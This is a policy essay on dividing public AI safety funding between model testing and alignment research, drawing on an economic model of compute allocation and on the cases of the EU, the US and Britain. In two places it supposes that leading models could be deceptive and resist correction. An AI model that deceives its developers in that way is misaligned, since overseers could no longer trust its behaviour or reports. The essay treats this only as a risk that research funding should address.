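In a paper dated November 2026, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, presents a mathematical model of one AI company and a regulator that tries to make a catastrophe less likely. The company divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers, starting at 50%, 5% and 45%. Over 18 months, its AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts.

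Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if the company keeps these shares, and also tries 25%. The 75% figure comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Both figures are judgements, and the results depend on them.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which multiplies the danger at every later moment by *e*^(−*S*). Half of the learning happens without any dedicated computing, for example by studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the computing it gets. If safety's share of computing is *s*, the speed of learning compared with its starting speed is

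½ + ½ × √(*s* ÷ 5%)

Nearly tripling the share, from 5% to 14.8%, therefore speeds up learning by only 36%.

The regulator can cut service to customers by up to 11.5% during the 18 months. If it uses that cut to keep safety's share of the computing at 14.8% throughout, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If it concentrates the extra safety work at the start, the chance falls to 51%. In that case, safety gets more than a third of the computing at first and is back at 5% by the time the AI is halfway to its final ability. Early research helps more because it reduces every danger that comes after it.

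Gan's main result is that the extra safety computing should come from customers during the 18 months if they could later use all the computing power that capability research frees when it finishes. Customers would then lose a lot if the research were slowed. If they could use less than 63.5% of the company's total computing at that point, they would lose less from a delay, and capability research should give up some of its share too. If capability research starts with more than 64% of the computing, it should contribute even if customers could use everything it frees. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at least 73% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers.

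Little of this carries over to public budgets. A testing institute has no paying customers and no capability research to slow down, so the 63.5% threshold doesn't apply to it. The model also treats safety research as a single stock of knowledge, without distinguishing tests from training methods, so it can't show how to divide money between them. Gan also assumes diminishing returns, which nobody has measured for public grants.

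The advice to spend early might apply here, but only to knowledge that lasts, because in Gan's main calculations safety knowledge never goes out of date. A good training method might stay useful for years, which would be a reason to fund alignment research early. A test set that models master within a year has to be replaced, so a government can't buy all its testing at the start. This difference affects when to fund each, but not what share of the budget each should get.

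Gan's results also suggest what a funder should find out before committing. In one version of the model, a regulator has to fix the shares without knowing how safety research works. Knowing whether safety work also speeds up capability research would reduce the worst-case risk by up to 5.9 percentage points, while knowing whether safety research is unusually weak would not reduce it at all. If real research resembles the model, a grant-maker might do better to check proposals for side effects on capabilities than to try to predict which ones will succeed.

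### Where the next pound does most

Safety spending lowers risk only if the work would not have happened anyway, the result arrives in time and somebody acts on it. It does more good if the result stays useful for longer. These conditions multiply, so spending that completely fails one of them does not lower risk at all. Testing and alignment research tend to fail different conditions.

**Legal power.** A test is worth most to a government that can stop a release, as the worked example showed. But tests can also inform decisions that require no power over developers, such as whether government agencies should use a model and when to warn banks about a new threat. The Institute for Progress describes how American officials hurriedly called in bank chiefs after Anthropic released Mythos, while the agency that protects critical infrastructure still had no access to the model weeks later. A testing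 centre with early access and the right to brief other agencies could have prepared them, even without power over Anthropic.

**What only a state can do.** Some tests need secret information, such as nuclear weapon designs, and somewhere to keep a company's model safe from foreign spies. Few companies or universities could run them. The Federation of American Scientists recommends a sealed facility for these tests and cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough, compared with 16,000 for training one of Meta's large models. The security may therefore well cost more than the chips.

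Alignment research rarely needs access to state secrets, but it may need long-term government support. Bengio and colleagues suggest prizes and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to pay for a product if someone develops it. A government could offer a prize for a training method that removes deception from a leading model. It would pay only for success, but it would need a reliable test for deception to know whether anyone had won.

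**What others already fund.** Public money makes the most difference when it funds tests that developers would rather avoid or alignment methods with little commercial value. Repeating a test whose results another government would share adds the least.

The right split depends partly on how soon a government needs results. Testers can usually report within weeks, while a research grant may run for three years. If a minister expects a dangerous model next spring, money for tests and existing safeguards will help more than a new grant. If the danger is several years away, the grant has to start now, because emergency funding can't produce three years of research at once. Automated researchers like Anthropic's could speed up the research, at least for failures that already have good benchmarks.

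The value of testing and alignment research depends partly on how long their products stay useful. Suppose a test set stays useful for one year and a training method for five. If they are otherwise equal, the test set has to be five times as likely to lead to action to be worth the same. But there is little evidence that alignment methods last. Developers still use reinforcement learning from human feedback many years after its invention, but alignment midtraining proved brittle after small changes to later training. Testing software and experienced staff also outlast any one test set, so some spending on testing has lasting value.

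### A country that can block a model

The case for spending additional money on testing is stronger where a government has binding powers. The European Union comes closest to having them, and a good test there can lead directly to a decision. The European Commission relies heavily on contractors, so more money for testers would make its new powers easier to use.

Binding powers also weaken the case for public alignment grants. A company that can't sell its model until it is safe has a strong reason to pay for a fix itself. Government funding for the same research would mostly save the company money.

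This money should go to better tests rather than just more of them. In the worked example, a test quickly lost its value if it missed dangerous models, especially when it was checking repaired ones.

Developers could pay for most of this testing instead of taxpayers. Bengio and colleagues argue that developers should have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, partly because it is unclear whether governments can build enough expertise quickly. The government would then check the developers' evidence and run some tests of its own. Checking would still take experts, but probably fewer than running all the tests. A country that made developers pay could move some public money back to alignment research and still enforce the law.

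Alignment research could also deserve the larger share if the tests worked but models kept failing them. If every leading model turned out to be deceptive and no company could correct this, another test would only confirm the problem. The country would need new methods for correcting the models, and companies might not share any they found, so public research would be worth much more.

All of this assumes that the officials who can block a release listen to the testers. The United States blocked Mythos while largely ignoring CAISI, so more money for CAISI's tests would do less good than one would expect from the government's power over releases.

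### A country that can only ask

If a country has a competent testing team but no binding powers, extra money is probably better spent on alignment research than on more testing. Britain is in this position. Ministers would probably learn something from another round of capability tests by AISI, but the results would be unlikely to stop a launch.

British alignment research, by contrast, seems short of money. The Alignment Project turned down 41 shortlisted proposals and has not opened a second round. At the average grant, funding all 41 would cost about £18 million, or 15% of the extra £120 million for AISI. Some may have found other funders or deserved rejection, so £18 million is an upper limit on what that shortlist could use. Even so, Britain could expand alignment research considerably without cutting any existing tests.

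The main objection is that developers can ignore a training method as easily as a test result. This is a serious problem for grants that end with a published paper. It matters less for methods that cost developers little, or that they have agreed in advance to try. Britain should therefore prefer projects that have some way to get their methods used in a real model.

Funding alignment research by cutting testing would be riskier than funding it with new money. Companies let AISI see unreleased models partly because its testers find flaws the companies want to fix. If AISI stopped finding them, it could lose that access, and its alignment researchers would lose a way to try their methods on the best models. If ministers expect a dangerous model within months, they also have good reason to put urgent tests and warnings first.

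Britain could raise alignment funding in steps without first settling on an exact ratio, and watch for signs that it has gone too far, such as testers missing important releases or grant reviewers accepting proposals they would once have rejected. If Parliament gave AISI or a regulator the power to stop a release, the argument for testing would become much stronger, and additional money might well be better spent there.
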